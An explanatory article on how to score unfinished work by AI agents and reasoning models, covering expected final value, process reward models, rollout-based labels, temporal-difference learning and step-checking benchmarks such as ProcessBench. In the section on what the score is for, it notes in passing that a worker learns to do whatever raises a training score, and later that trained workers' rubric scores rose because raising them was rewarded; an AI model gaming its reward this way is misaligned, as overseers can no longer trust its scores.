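# How evaluators should score unfinished work whose eventual quality is uncertain

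## What can be scored before work is finished

Evaluating unfinished work means scoring it before anyone can see how it turns out. A thesis supervisor does this after reading two chapters of five. Developers of AI systems do it constantly, because a language model may write pages of reasoning before it answers, and a coding agent (a program in which a language model reads files, edits them and runs tests on its own) may take hundreds of steps before it submits anything. The evaluator is whatever produces the score, which can be a person, a trained model or an ordinary program. The worker is the system that does the work.

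The simplest approach is to wait and use an outcome reward, which scores only the finished result, such as whether the tests pass. This score is hard to dispute, but it comes late and is coarse. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes two failed runs of a coding agent. In one, the agent reproduces the bug and finds the responsible module but does not finish the repair. In the other, it browses unrelated files. Both runs earn zero, although an evaluator who checked halfway through could have told them apart and stopped the second one early.

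Halfway through an attempt, an evaluator could report how good the work is now, how good the finished work is likely to be, or that forecast lowered to allow for the evaluator's uncertainty. It isn't obvious which to report, and the choice matters because each score can rank a different attempt first.

### The value of an unfinished state

The unfinished state is everything the worker has done so far on a task. For a coding agent, that includes the files it has opened, its edits and the test output. For a chain of reasoning, it is the steps written so far, which papers often call a prefix. The worker's policy is its rule for choosing the next step. A language model's policy is partly random, so the same worker can start twice from the same state and get different results. A rollout is one sampled continuation carried through to the end.

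Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems through rewards, has a standard measure of what a state is worth. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the value function V(s) as the expected sum of rewards from state s onward when the worker follows a policy π. If the only reward comes at the end, the sum has a single term:

V(s) = E[R | s, π]

Here R is the outcome reward, and E is the average over all the ways the policy might continue. When R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this average is the probability of success, which is how Yao and colleagues write it for coding agents. Nobody can compute it exactly for a realistic worker, but one can estimate it by averaging the results of many rollouts. If 14 of 20 rollouts pass the tests, the estimate is 0.70.

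A state has a value only relative to a stated worker, written as π in the formula. The same half-written proof might be worth 0.9 if a strong mathematician continues it and 0.1 if a first-year student does. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) defines the success probability of a partial solution relative to a particular language model. A forecast that is right for one worker may therefore be wrong for another, or for the same worker after more training.

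### Three attempts, three scores

Suppose a worker has made three unfinished attempts at the same software repair. Attempt A handles the easy cases, but its design probably can't handle the hard ones. In attempt B, the worker has written very little code but has found the source of the fault. Attempt C is an ambitious, partly completed rewrite, and evaluators disagree about whether it will work once finished.

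**Current quality** is how correct, complete or good the work is, or appears to be, as it stands. In this example, it is the share of the requirements that the code meets today. **Expected final value**, V(s), is the average quality the finished work would have if a stated worker continued from this state. In practice, the score is someone's estimate of V(s). Here, four evaluators each estimate the chance that the same worker, continuing from this state, will produce a repair that passes every test.

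| Attempt | Current quality | Four estimates of final success | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean less one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.32, 0.32, 0.28, 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

A ranks first by current quality, but C ranks first by the mean forecast, with B just behind and A far lower. A's 0.60 is the share of requirements it meets now, and its 0.30 is the chance that it will meet them all. These are different scales, so the lower number does not mean that anyone expects A to get worse.

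The last column gives a score with an **uncertainty penalty**, an amount subtracted because the evaluator is unsure. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a common form of this kind of score, the mean minus λ times the standard deviation, where a larger λ means a larger penalty. With λ at 1, C falls to 0.55 and B has the highest score. B scores higher than C for any λ above one third.

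B's 0.70 already allows for the three times in ten that the worker fails, so the penalty is for the possibility that 0.70 is wrong. The standard deviation in the table measures how much four evaluators disagree, whereas Li and colleagues take theirs from a single model that also predicts its own reliability. Which of these kinds of uncertainty deserves a penalty is a separate question. Either way, the penalised figure is no longer a forecast. If the mean estimates are right, attempts like C succeed 75 times in 100, and the 0.55 is a deliberately cautious number for use in a decision.

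### What the work would earn today

A fourth quantity, the **value if stopped now**, is what the work would earn if the worker handed it in at this moment. People easily confuse it with current quality, but it also depends on the grading rule. If the repair must pass every test to count, A, B and C would all earn zero today, despite A's 60 percent. If the customer pays for each requirement met, A would earn 0.60.

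Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, relate the probability that a model's answer would be correct if it stopped reasoning now to the probability that its eventual answer will be correct. Suppose two chains of reasoning each have a 50 percent chance of ending correct, but the current answer has a 75 percent chance of being correct in the first and a 25 percent chance in the second. Stopping now would raise expected accuracy by 25 percentage points in the first and lower it by 25 in the second. The forecast of eventual correctness is the same for both, so it is not enough to decide whether to stop.

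Watching the forecast over time doesn't help either. Zhou and colleagues show, from standard probability theory, that an exact forecast has no predictable drift if the way of continuing the work is fixed. Suppose the worker on attempt B is about to run a test, with a 60 percent chance that the result raises the forecast to 0.90 and a 40 percent chance that it lowers it to 0.40. The average of those is 0.70, which is the current forecast. If the average were different, the evaluator should have reported that number instead. The forecast already accounts for whatever good or harm further work is likely to do, so a steady forecast is no evidence that further work is harmless.

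In one of their experiments, they took 90 points at which a small reasoning model had the correct answer to a mathematics problem. They then inserted a false hint into its reasoning, a sentence that reported an error and gave a wrong answer. When the model had to answer immediately, it was right only 32.2 percent of the time. When it was allowed to continue reasoning, it ended up right 93.6 percent of the time, compared with 94.4 percent without the hint. The hint sharply lowered the value if stopped now but barely changed the expected final value, so an evaluator that judged these chains by their current answers would have discarded most of them.

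### Two meanings of "process reward model"

Much of the research on scoring partial work uses the term "process reward model" for a model trained to score each step or unfinished state, whereas an outcome reward scores only the result. The term covers two kinds of model. One estimates V(s), the expected final success from state s, and the other checks whether a step is correct given what came before it.

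Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, would reserve the name "process reward model" for a model that checks whether a step is correct, and call one that estimates eventual success a value model. Usage remains inconsistent. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) defines the score as the likelihood that a step is correct in its context, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as the probability that the partial solution leads to a correct final answer. In work on agents, *AgentPRM* (2025) trains its process reward model to predict future success, whereas Yao and colleagues contrast their own success forecasts with process reward models, which they take to score a local action. The survey by Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, allows either meaning by having such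 models predict "per-step correctness, plausibility, or progress". Papers often do not say which meaning they intend, though Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, specify step correctness in a footnote.

The checker and the estimator of final success give different results whenever a worker makes a mistake and then repairs it. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) use a strict checker that counts a chain of reasoning as wrong from its first error onward. The basic form of this rule sets self-correction aside, so a verdict of "wrong" never changes. An estimate of final success can rise again after an error, and it should if the worker is good at catching its own mistakes. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes how using rollouts to label steps as correct or incorrect can give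 a wrong step a high label because the worker later corrects itself, or a right step a low label because the worker later makes a mistake. The paper treats both as noise, which they are for a checker, but an estimator of final success is supposed to take later corrections and mistakes into account.

Zhang and colleagues trained one model on about 860,000 examples with labels from rollouts, and another on about 264,000 with human judgements of each step. At finding the first wrong step in mathematical solutions, the model trained on human labels averaged 56.5 on a 100-point measure that combines accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions, and the one trained on rollouts averaged 40.1. At picking the best of eight finished solutions, the rollout-trained model did slightly better, with 65.9 percent correct against 64.9. A good score on one task is therefore weak evidence about performance on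 the other.

A step checker does not fully measure current quality either. It might find no errors in attempt B, whose few steps are all sound, even though the code meets only a tenth of the requirements.

### What the score is for

Which number to report depends on the decision it will inform. When the score is used to train the worker, it rewards steps taken before the work is finished. The useful quantity is then often **progress**, the change in expected final value caused by one step, which is called the advantage in reinforcement learning. An edit that raises B from 0.70 to 0.80 has made 0.10 of progress, even if it adds little code. A score used for training must also meet requirements that other uses don't impose, because the worker will learn to do whatever raises it.

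Scores can be less accurate if they are used to choose which attempts to continue. Yao and colleagues, who use early scores for both choosing and training, explain that picking the most promising attempts in a group requires only the right order. Their training method subtracts the group's average score, so the gaps between attempts matter, but an error shared by every score does not. Scores of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.55 for A, B and C are each 0.20 below the mean forecasts, but they would still work for both purposes.

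They would not work for deciding whether to continue at all. *OS-Pruner* (2026) trains a stopping rule that continues a chain of reasoning only when the expected improvement in the answer is worth more than the extra text. *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026) compares the value of stopping with the value of continuing, which already includes a penalty for another step, and stops unless continuing is worth more. Both comparisons depend on the actual level of the score. Suppose an unfinished repair is worth nothing, and finishing an attempt takes resources worth 0.60 of a success. Then B and C are both worth continuing, but an evaluator that scores them 0.20 too low would abandon both.

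The forecasts in the example are also much better than an evaluator can count on early in a real run. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, used 147,002 coding-agent runs to test whether the opening part of a run separates successful from failed attempts at the same task. After 20,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), the predictors they tested did about as well as a coin toss. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) similarly finds that predictors meant to tell users when to stop a run, retry it or switch models mostly pick up how hard the issue is and how able the model is, and little about the run itself. Yao and colleagues had more success with a judge that compares attempts side by side at later points. With one model, the attempts their method chose solved 67.6 percent of tasks, compared with 58.6 percent for attempts chosen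 at random. An evaluator may therefore be able to tell B from C at the halfway point, but shouldn't assume so.

An evaluator may also have to grade a run that stopped early because the budget ran out or something blocked the worker. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) builds on the "anytime" algorithm, an idea it traces to Dean and Boddy in 1988, which gives the best solution so far whenever a user interrupts it. The method makes a model summarise its best answer at set points in its reasoning and grades each answer, so each grade measures what the work would be worth if it stopped there. For agents that operate websites and desktop programs, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends a detailed score for how well the agent carried out the parts of the task and a separate pass or fail for whether the user got what they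 wanted. A merged score would either reward effort that left the user with nothing or punish the agent for faults outside its control. An agent that fills in a booking form correctly and then finds that the site is down would get most of the first score but fail the second.

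## Estimating how the finished work will turn out

The four evaluators in the running example simply stated their forecasts for A, B and C. A trained model or a program needs a method for producing forecasts, and most methods start from attempts that a worker has already finished. The most direct method is to finish the same piece of unfinished work many times and count the successes.

### Counting successful rollouts

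To estimate the value of attempt B this way, an engineer saves a copy of its files and history, lets the worker continue to the end, and runs the tests. The engineer then restores the copy and repeats the process. If K of N rollouts succeed, the estimate of V(s) is K/N. This is Monte Carlo estimation, or estimating an average by random sampling. It is unbiased (right on average) as long as the system that finishes the work is the one whose success the evaluator wants to predict.

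Any single estimate may still be well off. If the true probability of success is p, the typical size of the error is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

Research in this area commonly uses eight rollouts per state. With N = 8 and p = 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25/8), or about 0.18. An attempt with an even chance of success will score 0.25 or lower, or 0.75 or higher, about 29 percent of the time.

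That is usually good enough to tell A from B if their true values are 0.30 and 0.70, but not nearly good enough to tell B from C if C's true value is 0.75. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts, and the engineer would need about 640 rollouts of each attempt for the gap between B and C to be twice its standard error.

Scoring every step takes even more computation. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, point out that running eight rollouts from each step of a ten-step solution takes 80 rollouts. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this number with a binary search, which starts rollouts from the middle of the solution. If none succeeds, the first error is probably in the first half, and if any does, the search moves to the second half. A ten-step solution then needs about four checks, or 32 rollouts.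 But the search only locates the first bad step, and leaves most other states without a value.

### Soft and hard labels

Researchers mostly use these counts as labels to train a model that scores new work without any rollouts. An influential early example is *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which defined the quality of a step in a mathematical solution as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A second language model, the "completer", wrote eight endings from each step, and a program compared their answers with the known answer.

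The count gives either a soft label, K/N, or a hard label, which is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 if none does.

Suppose two of eight rollouts from attempt A pass the tests. A's soft label, the fraction of rollouts that pass, is 0.25, and its hard label is 1 because at least one passes. If six of eight rollouts from attempt B pass, its soft label is 0.75 but its hard label is also 1, so the hard labels don't distinguish the two attempts. If each of N rollouts passes with probability p, the chance of a hard label of 1 is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 0.30 for A, that chance is 94 percent with eight rollouts. With more rollouts, A's soft label settles near 0.30 while its hard label becomes almost certain to be 1.

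A hard label is a poor forecast. It works better as a rough check on the steps so far, because if a rollout reached the right answer from here, perhaps nothing had yet gone fatally wrong. Too many rollouts make even this check less reliable. The *Math-Shepherd* team labelled 160 steps by hand and found that hard labels agreed with theirs 86 percent of the time at N = 4 and less often as N rose, whereas soft labels kept moving closer to the human ones. Hard labels get worse because each extra rollout gives a flawed step another chance to get a 1. If the completer succeeds from such a step 5 percent of the time, the step has a 19 percent chance of a hard label of 1 with four rollouts and a 96 percent chance with 64. Still, models trained on either kind of label were about equally good at picking correct solutions.

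*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) treats K, the number of successes in N attempts, as a random draw that depends on an unknown success rate, and shows that hard labels of 1 are least reliable when K/N is low. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, the expected rate is 0.10 after zero successes in eight attempts and 0.20 after one. The two states probably differ little in value, but the first is labeled 0 and the second 1.

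### Models that learn the forecast

A process reward model trained on soft labels is a value estimator in the sense of the previous section. Later work has kept this basic method but changed the setup around it. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) gives one model two outputs to cover both meanings of "process reward model". One is trained on another language model's judgments of whether the current step is correct, and the other is trained on rollouts to predict how likely the partial solution is to succeed.

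A line of code is usually too small to judge as a step, so Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *FunPRM*, prompt the worker to organise its program into functions and score the program after each one. Rollout labels for unfinished programs are noisy, but unit tests give reliable results for finished ones, so they use the test results to correct the labels. Their method adds an adjustable correction to each label, trains the scoring model on the corrected labels for one update, and checks how well the model then predicts the test results of finished programs. It then adjusts the corrections to improve those predictions. When the resulting model chose among eight programs for each of 131 recent problems, 80.9 percent of its choices were correct, against 79.4 percent for a model that scored only finished programs. The difference is two problems, which is weak evidence that the partial scores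 helped.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build the forecast out of smaller probabilities. Their model estimates h(t), the chance that step t makes the first fatal error, given that no earlier step did. The chance of getting through t steps without one is:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

If the three steps of a solution have h values of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05, S(3) is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 0.68. Once the solution is finished, S(3) is the probability that its answer is correct. Before then, S(t) differs from V(s) because it leaves out errors the worker has yet to make. S(1) could be close to 1 after a faultless first step, even on a problem that the worker nearly always fails.

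### Learning from the next estimate

A rollout ends in a 0 or a 1, and that result reflects everything that happened after the state in question. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton proposed in 1988, avoids some of this noise by training each estimate towards the next one. For work with a single reward at the end, the rule is:

V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + η [V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)]

Here s_t is the state after t steps, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the estimate. At the last step, the outcome reward R replaces V(s_{t+1}). *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) applies the same idea to a language model's response, where each new token makes a new state. The evaluator learns to match its own prediction one token later, except at the final token, where it learns to match the actual result.

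In the previous section, attempt B stood at 0.70 and was about to run a test, with a 60 percent chance of moving to 0.90 and a 40 percent chance of moving to 0.40. With η at 0.1, a good result raises the estimate for the state before the test to 0.72, and a bad one lowers it to 0.67. On average these changes cancel out, because 0.70 was already right.

Using the next estimate as the training target, called the temporal-difference target, reduces the target's variance, which is its average squared distance from its mean. If the evaluator waits for the final result, the target is 1 with probability 0.70 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. If it uses the next estimate, the target is 0.90 or 0.40, and the variance is 0.06. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) derives the general result that, when the next estimates are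 exact, both targets have the same average and the temporal-difference target has the lower variance. The difference, 0.15 here, is the uncertainty that remains after the next step.

But estimates of the next state are never exact, and this method passes their errors back to earlier steps. Suppose the evaluator values the state after a passed test at 1.00 instead of the correct 0.90. The average target for B becomes 0.6 × 1.00 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.76, and only a better estimate of the later state, not more examples of the same step, will bring it back to 0.70. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this bias as the tradeoff for low variance and notes that it shrinks as the estimates improve.

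An evaluator can mix the two methods. Murphy describes a weighted average of targets that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the evaluator uses only the next estimate, and at λ = 1 it uses only the final result.

The best setting seems to depend on the field. In the robotics paper, temporal-difference training gave much more consistent scores over the course of a run, though consistent scores can still be inaccurate. For language models, *Le Critique* (2026) advises against low values of λ because of the bias. Its simplest method labels every prefix of a response with that response's final reward. This amounts to a rollout count with N = 1, which would be useless for a single state, but a model trained on many responses can average over similar states. One plausible reason for the disagreement is that a response may run to thousands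 of tokens, which gives an error many updates through which to spread.

The estimates may also never settle. Murphy warns of instability when a neural network or other approximate model learns from its own estimates on data from a different policy. In one classic example with seven states, the estimates grow without limit even though every reward, and therefore every true value, is zero. An evaluator that learns by temporal differences from an older worker's logs meets all three of Murphy's conditions. It won't necessarily diverge, but its designers should check whether it does.

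### Who finishes the work

All of these methods estimate success for whoever produced the endings. Using the strongest available model to produce them reduces failures unrelated to the state, but that model also succeeds from states where the actual worker could not.

Suppose attempt A has a design that probably can't handle the hard cases. The original worker tends to keep the design and succeeds 30 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent when it continues attempt B. A stronger model notices the flaw in A, replaces the design and succeeds 90 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for B. An evaluator trained on the stronger model's rollouts will score A at about 0.90 and B at about 0.85, and will recommend A, even though the original worker would do better with B. These scores are accurate for the stronger model, but for the original worker they overrate A by about 0.60 and B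 by about 0.15, so subtracting a constant from both would not correct the ranking.

*Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example in which the problem is to find the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. The unfinished solution correctly sets (x + y)(x − y) = 133, but then factors 133 as 13 × 10, which is 130. A weak model continues with those factors and gets fractions and a wrong answer. A strong model detects that x and y would not be whole numbers, finds the correct factors, 19 and 7, and gets the right answer, 205.

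The way a worker finishes a task also changes as it learns. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, therefore collects new rollouts after each round of training and retrains the scoring model on them. Within a round, the method penalises the worker for moving too far from the version that produced the rollouts, because the scores become less accurate as it does. A result in *Math-Shepherd* suggests what happens without fresh labels. On a set of 500 harder mathematics problems, choosing among 256 answers by a scoring model's scores solved 37.3 percent, compared with 35.1 percent for a majority vote. After the worker had trained on that model's scores, the majority vote did better, with 42.3 percent to 41.1. The team suspected that the scoring model was no longer good enough for the stronger worker, though training the worker directly on the model's scores may also have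 contributed.

Ding and colleagues try to remove the finisher's ability from the label. They divide the finisher's success rate from a step by its success rate on the whole problem, and cap the result at 1. A weak model that solves the problem 40 percent of the time from the start and 30 percent from this step gives 0.75, and so does a strong model with rates of 80 and 60 percent. This makes labels from different models easier to combine. But 0.75 is not either model's chance of success, so it should not be used to decide whether to continue.

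### Repairs, luck and weak finishers

Much of the research uses rollouts as a cheap substitute for human judgements of each step, in which case the finisher's later repairs and mistakes are the label noise mentioned in the previous section. Ding and colleagues compared rollout labels with human ones on 3,400 solutions. Rollout labels that placed the first error too early were concentrated on problems the finisher rarely solved. For the more capable of the two models they examined most closely, labels that placed the error too late were concentrated on problems the model usually solved.

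A stronger finisher removes one kind of error and adds another, which may be why the evidence on finisher strength is mixed. *Math-Shepherd* got better labels from larger finishers. In *Athena*, a weak model's labels were 78.2 percent accurate and a strong model's were 83.4 percent accurate, based on solutions to 50 problems. But size made little difference in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, where hard labels from general-purpose models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) agreed with human labels 61.0 and 63.1 percent of the time.

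That last paper addresses the repairs by having a language model read each successful rollout. If a later step explicitly corrects the step under review, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. With the 7-billion-parameter finisher, this raised agreement from 61.0 to as much as 71.0 percent. *Athena* instead keeps only the steps on which a weak and a strong finisher agree, and reaches 94.1 percent. Two weak finishers reached 82.3 percent and two strong ones 85.6, so most of the benefit comes from pairing models that make different mistakes.

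Both remedies improve a step checker but make a forecast worse, because a forecast should count the repairs. The agreement filter also removes states such as attempt A, where the outcome depends on who finishes the work. A forecaster needs examples of these states most.

Luck is different because it comes from a weakness in the outcome reward. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a worker who guesses is right a quarter of the time. Eight rollouts from a hopeless state then have a 90 percent chance of at least one success, which is enough to earn the state a hard label of 1. *Athena* converts such questions to open-ended ones for this reason. A soft label of 0.25 would correctly predict the mark, but not whether the worker understood anything. A repair that passes a thin set of tests raises the same problem.

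### When the work cannot be repeated

Rollouts only work if someone can return to the unfinished state and try again. This is often possible for a code repair, but it takes a lot of computation. Labeling one attempt with eight rollouts from each of 40 steps would mean finishing the job 320 times. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, point out that an agent may be unable to undo actions such as sending an email or deleting a file.

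Some methods don't need to restart the work from a partly finished state. Choudhury runs the worker on each task many times from the beginning and averages the results of all runs that pass through the same state and action. This suits a text game, where tasks restart cleanly and states recur, but works much less well for open-ended work. Temporal-difference learning can use a single record of each run. Zheng and colleagues also survey "implicit" process reward models, which need no step labels and derive their scores from final results or from the model itself.

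Oh and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, take the score from a comparison of two existing models. One is the worker after reinforcement learning. The other is its reference, the version from which that training began. Such training often maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for departing from the reference. In a given state, the best policy under this rule multiplies the reference's probability for each action a by exp(A(s, a)/β), where A is the advantage of that action. Rearranging gives the score, which they call the progress advantage:

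A(s, a) = β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

An action has an advantage of 0.69β if training doubled its probability from 0.2 to 0.4, and −1.39β if training cut it from 0.2 to 0.05. The idea is that training makes actions that lead to reward more likely, so the changes in probability show which actions those are. Earlier versions of the method assumed that the action fully determines the next state, as it does when a model only adds text. Oh and colleagues prove that the formula for the advantage still holds when a website or a customer may respond unpredictably.

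They tested it on four sets of agent tasks by choosing one of eight runs for each task. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the chosen runs succeeded 62.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 54.7 percent for a random choice and 55.8 percent for the best competing score. A perfect chooser would have reached 67.5 percent. The gains came mainly from online shopping and airline customer service. On the other two sets, the chosen runs did no better than a single run where the model always took its most probable next token.

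The proof assumes that training has reached the best possible policy and that the evaluator has the true reference. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can rarely check the first condition and that developers often don't release the reference model. To see how much the reference matters, they trained a small model on a box-pushing puzzle and used the score to pick one of 128 runs for each of 64 starting positions. This method found a successful run every time with the true reference, but beat a random choice by only 4.1 percentage points when they used a related base model instead.

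Even an exact progress advantage would not replace V(s), because it compares an action with the alternatives in the same state and, by design, leaves out how promising that state is. The worker on a doomed attempt can still score well by taking the best available step. The score can therefore help find the step where a run went wrong, but it can't show whether B's chance of success is 0.70 or 0.07.

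## Judging the work as it stands

An evaluator can score the work already done instead of using rollouts or learned forecasts to predict the finished result. For attempt B, it could count the requirements that the code meets, which gives the current quality of 0.10, or check the worker's steps for mistakes. Much of the research is about finding mistakes, mostly in mathematical solutions, whose steps are easier to mark right or wrong than edits to a program.

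### Human labels and the first error

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) asked people to mark each step of a language model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral. A positive step is correct and reasonable, and a negative one is incorrect or unreasonable. A neutral step is ambiguous, such as a poor suggestion that is still technically valid. The labellers produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To make the labels more informative, the researchers favoured solutions that ended in a wrong answer but were rated highly by their best grading model. The grading model must have missed at least one mistake in each of these.

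A model trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the product of those probabilities is the score for the whole solution. Picking the highest-scoring of many solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems gave the right answer 78.2 percent of the time. On 234 newer exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, this method was right 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for a model trained only on final answers and 61.3 percent for a majority vote. The two models had very different training sets, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment with matched data.

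The product of the step probabilities is an awkward score for unfinished work because it falls as the number of steps grows. If every step has a 0.98 chance of being correct, the score is 0.82 after 10 steps and 0.45 after 40. An evaluator that uses it to compare attempts of different lengths will tend to favour those that have barely started.

Lightman and colleagues used labels only up to the first incorrect step. What "correct" means after that point is debatable. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a step that calculates x = 2 when x should be 3. The later algebra may be valid, but it uses the wrong number. The usual solution is the strict rule that Jia and colleagues use, which counts a prefix as wrong once it contains an error. The evaluator then only has to find the first error or report that there is none.

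*ProcessBench* tests evaluators on 3,400 solutions. Its main measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of how often the evaluator finds the exact first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a sound one. With accuracies of 48.0 and 90.1 percent, F1 is 2 × 48.0 × 90.1 / (48.0 + 90.1), or 62.6. An evaluator that accepts every solution has accuracies of 0 and 100 percent, so its F1 is 0.

Even experts find this task difficult. The *ProcessBench* annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could see a reference solution, but the team still discarded about 30 percent of solutions because no three out of five annotators agreed. Among the flawed solutions it kept from the hardest set of problems, the first three annotators agreed only 47.8 percent of the time.

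Evaluators sometimes disagree because they define errors differently. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step of a proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and marks the first step that isn't justified. *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. *LeanPRM* can therefore mark a true but unexplained step as the first error when *ProcessBench* would accept it. The *LeanPRM* team suspects that this difference explains most of its model's shortfall on *ProcessBench*, but has not tested this directly.

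### Model judges and rubrics

Human labels are expensive, so many developers ask a language model to review the steps instead. A prompted judge needs no special training and can output reasons for rejecting a step. When Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team tested several judges on *ProcessBench* in January 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini had an average F1 of 87.9, while its more general model GPT-4o scored 61.9. The best model the Qwen team trained itself scored 78.3. These models are now old, but the gap between the two OpenAI judges shows how much the choice of judge can matter.

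For work without a clear right or wrong, a judge usually needs a rubric, a list of criteria to check. The current quality of each of the three attempts is a simple rubric score. If the repair has ten requirements, attempt A meets six, B one and C three.

A more elaborate rubric can assess how the worker is going about the task. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) worked with clinicians on criteria for medical reasoning. The criteria cover whether the worker asks a clear question, finds relevant evidence, appraises it, applies it to the patient and reviews the conclusion. The team started with 26 yes-or-no criteria and tried them on 300 sample chains of reasoning. A program merged criteria whose verdicts nearly always matched, removed those that almost every chain passed or failed, and rewrote those that rarely applied. A medical expert reviewed the 15 that remained.

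During training, a model judge applied only the criteria that suited the current step. For instance, it judged a search for evidence by the criteria for finding evidence, and applied the criteria for reviewing the conclusion only to the final answer. When trained on both these scores and final answers, the smaller of two workers averaged 47.8 percent across seven medical tests, compared with 41.0 percent when trained on final answers alone. The larger worker averaged 61.2 percent, compared with 56.5 percent. When the researchers instead gave each run a single rubric score for all its steps, almost all of the gain disappeared. The workers' rubric scores also rose, but this is weaker evidence because training rewarded them for raising those scores.

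### The case for judging the present

An evaluator can score current quality without predicting anything about the worker. Attempt A meets 60 percent of the requirements today, no matter who finishes it. The evaluator also doesn't need rollouts or a known final answer to check them against. Lightman and colleagues expected easy-to-check answers to be rarer in more complex fields than in the mathematics problems they studied.

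People can also inspect the reasons for the score. "Step 7 divides by a quantity that may be zero" is a claim that someone can check and a worker can act on, whereas a forecast of 0.30 doesn't identify the problem. Inspecting the reasons matters for oversight too, since a developer may care which methods a worker uses as well as whether they succeed.

The third advantage is that a sound step checker does not reward a lucky answer. In *ProcessBench*, experts found errors in 3.5 percent of the solutions that reached the right answer to grade-school problems. The share rose with difficulty, to 18.8, 32.2 and finally 51.8 percent on the hardest set. An outcome reward would give all of these solutions full marks. That seems a serious weakness if the worker will later face problems with no answer key.

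### The Qwen team's comparison

A good step checker won't necessarily choose good answers. In the Qwen team's comparison, the model trained on human step labels from Lightman and colleagues' dataset was better at finding errors than the rollout-trained model but slightly worse at choosing finished answers. The comparison also includes a third model, trained on a 72-billion-parameter language model's judgments of the same 860,000 solutions that were labelled using rollouts. The scores for choosing answers are averages over seven sets of problems.

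| Source of step labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (average F1) | Best of eight (percent correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Majority vote, with no scoring model | none | not applicable | 66.2 |

The model trained on the judge's verdicts ranked second of the three on both tests, and no scoring model beat a simple majority vote. A perfect chooser would have reached 74.7 percent. The three models' scores differed by only one point when choosing answers, but by more than 16 when finding errors, so the results are only weak evidence that rollout labels are best for choosing answers.

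The team thinks the order reversed mainly because choosing the best of eight tests only the final answer. If the worker reaches the right answer through a flawed argument, a strict checker may mark the solution down and choose a worse one, while a checker that overlooks the flaw gets credit for choosing a right answer. To test this, the team looked at *ProcessBench* solutions with right answers and wrong steps. The model trained on human labels found the error in 38.2 percent of them on average, while one trained on an older set of rollout labels found it in 3.8 percent.

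Some scoring models also seem to have drifted towards judging the answer. Four publicly available models gave their lowest step score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40 percent of solutions. Developers may encourage this drift when they select models by how well the models choose finished answers.

How the step scores are combined also matters. The team multiplied them, which makes sense if each score is the probability that one step is correct. But a model trained on rollouts estimates the chance of eventual success at every step, so multiplying its scores counts the same risk more than once. If an attempt stands at 0.70 after each of three steps, multiplying gives 0.34, even though the forecast is still 0.70. In a separate test, rollout-trained models chose better answers when the team used only the last score. The 65.9 in the table may therefore understate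 what the rollout-trained model could do.

On grade-school problems, the model trained on rollout labels had the best F1, at 74.0, compared with 68.2 for the model trained on human labels and 60.9 for the one trained on the judge's labels. On the hardest set, its F1 fell to 19.8, while the other two scored 44.3 and 36.1, respectively. It accepted only 54.4 percent of sound solutions in that set, while the model trained on human labels accepted 86.3 percent. This fits Ding and colleagues' finding that rollout labels place errors too early mainly on problems the finisher rarely solves.

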